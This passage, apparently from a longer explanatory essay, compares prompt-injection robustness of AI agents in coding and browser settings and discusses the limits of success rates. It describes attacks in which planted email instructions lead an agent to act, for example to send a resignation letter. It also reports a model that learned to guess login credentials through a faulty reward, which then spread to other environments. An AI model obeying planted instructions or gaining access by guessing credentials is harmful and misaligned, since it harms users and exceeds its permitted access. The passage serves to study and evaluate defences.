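An agent's resistance to attack also depends on the kind of work it does. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

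By September the pattern had reversed. Shade succeeded in 0.18% of its attempts when Opus 5 worked through a graphical screen, compared with the 90.9% that Shade's stronger version reached in coding. The models and the attackers had both changed, so coding agents may not have become weaker, but the 0% in February was still no reason to stop testing them.

Anthropic built 110 browser test environments and allowed ten attack attempts in each. Without filters, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but none did with auto mode. Anthropic had developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so an attacker trained against auto mode itself might do better.

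A model can resist attacks well in one setting and poorly in another. In the July tests, Claude Mythos 5 resisted more than 99% of Shade's coding attacks, but without filters, at least one attack succeeded in 71 of 129 browser environments. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting that model's weaker resistance to injection beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis finds similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

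Later models have kept or extended the gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of attacks on its use of graphical screens.

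### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Text has no natural perturbation budget. An error of 0.1 metres in a car's distance reading is twice as large as one of 0.05 metres, but changes to an email can't be ranked by size in this way. Adding the word "not" can reverse the email's meaning, and adding a page of small talk may change nothing that matters. Patches that assume changes are small are therefore hard to transfer to language-model agents. For example, the penalty described earlier trains a robot to act the same way when its readings change slightly, but a language-model agent should act differently if the meeting time in an email changes from three o'clock to four.

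Testers limit the number of attempts instead. This limit resembles a budget in that more attempts can't lower an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. But the number of attempts measures the attacker's effort, not the size of the change, and some attackers use their attempts much better than others. Both versions of Shade had 200 attempts per scenario, but their success rates against Opus 5 were 2.7% and 90.9%. Rates from different companies are comparable only if the attacker and the scenarios are the same.

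Harm is also harder to score. A simulator can detect from a car's position whether it has left its lane, but whether sending a resignation letter is a violation depends on what the user wanted. For its browser tests, Anthropic avoids this problem by building environments in which a program can check whether the injection succeeded. Such a check can miss other damage. If the Atlas agent had ignored the order to resign but had become confused and never written the out-of-office reply, the attack would still have counted as a failure.

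A success rate also counts a trivial mistake the same as an emptied bank account. Anthropic checked its successful browser attacks by hand and judged them all to be of low severity. If an agent refused to read any email, attacks sent by email would never succeed, so testers also need to measure how well the agent does ordinary tasks, just as they report a robot's reward beside its cost.

A low rate of successful injections isn't a general measure of how safely an agent behaves, because resisting planted instructions is different from refusing a harmful request from the user. Opus 5.5 resisted injections well, but in Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

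Finally, it is often unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the weakness. The robots in earlier sections learned most or all of their behaviour that way. A language model is also trained to predict text and follow instructions, and its tendency to obey a planted order could come from any of these stages of training. Reinforcement learning may contribute by rewarding the agent for completing tasks, but Anthropic also uses it to teach models to resist planted orders. A developer could separate the effects by training copies of a model with and without one stage and attacking them all, but for a large model this would cost far more than retraining a simulated car.

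Sometimes the connection is clear. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some of its reinforcement-learning environments for computer use had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in environments the model hadn't trained on. Anthropic checked all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future training. The cause was a badly designed reward, as with the car whose penalty for crashing was too low. Nobody had planted any instructions, so testing only for prompt injection could have missed the problem.
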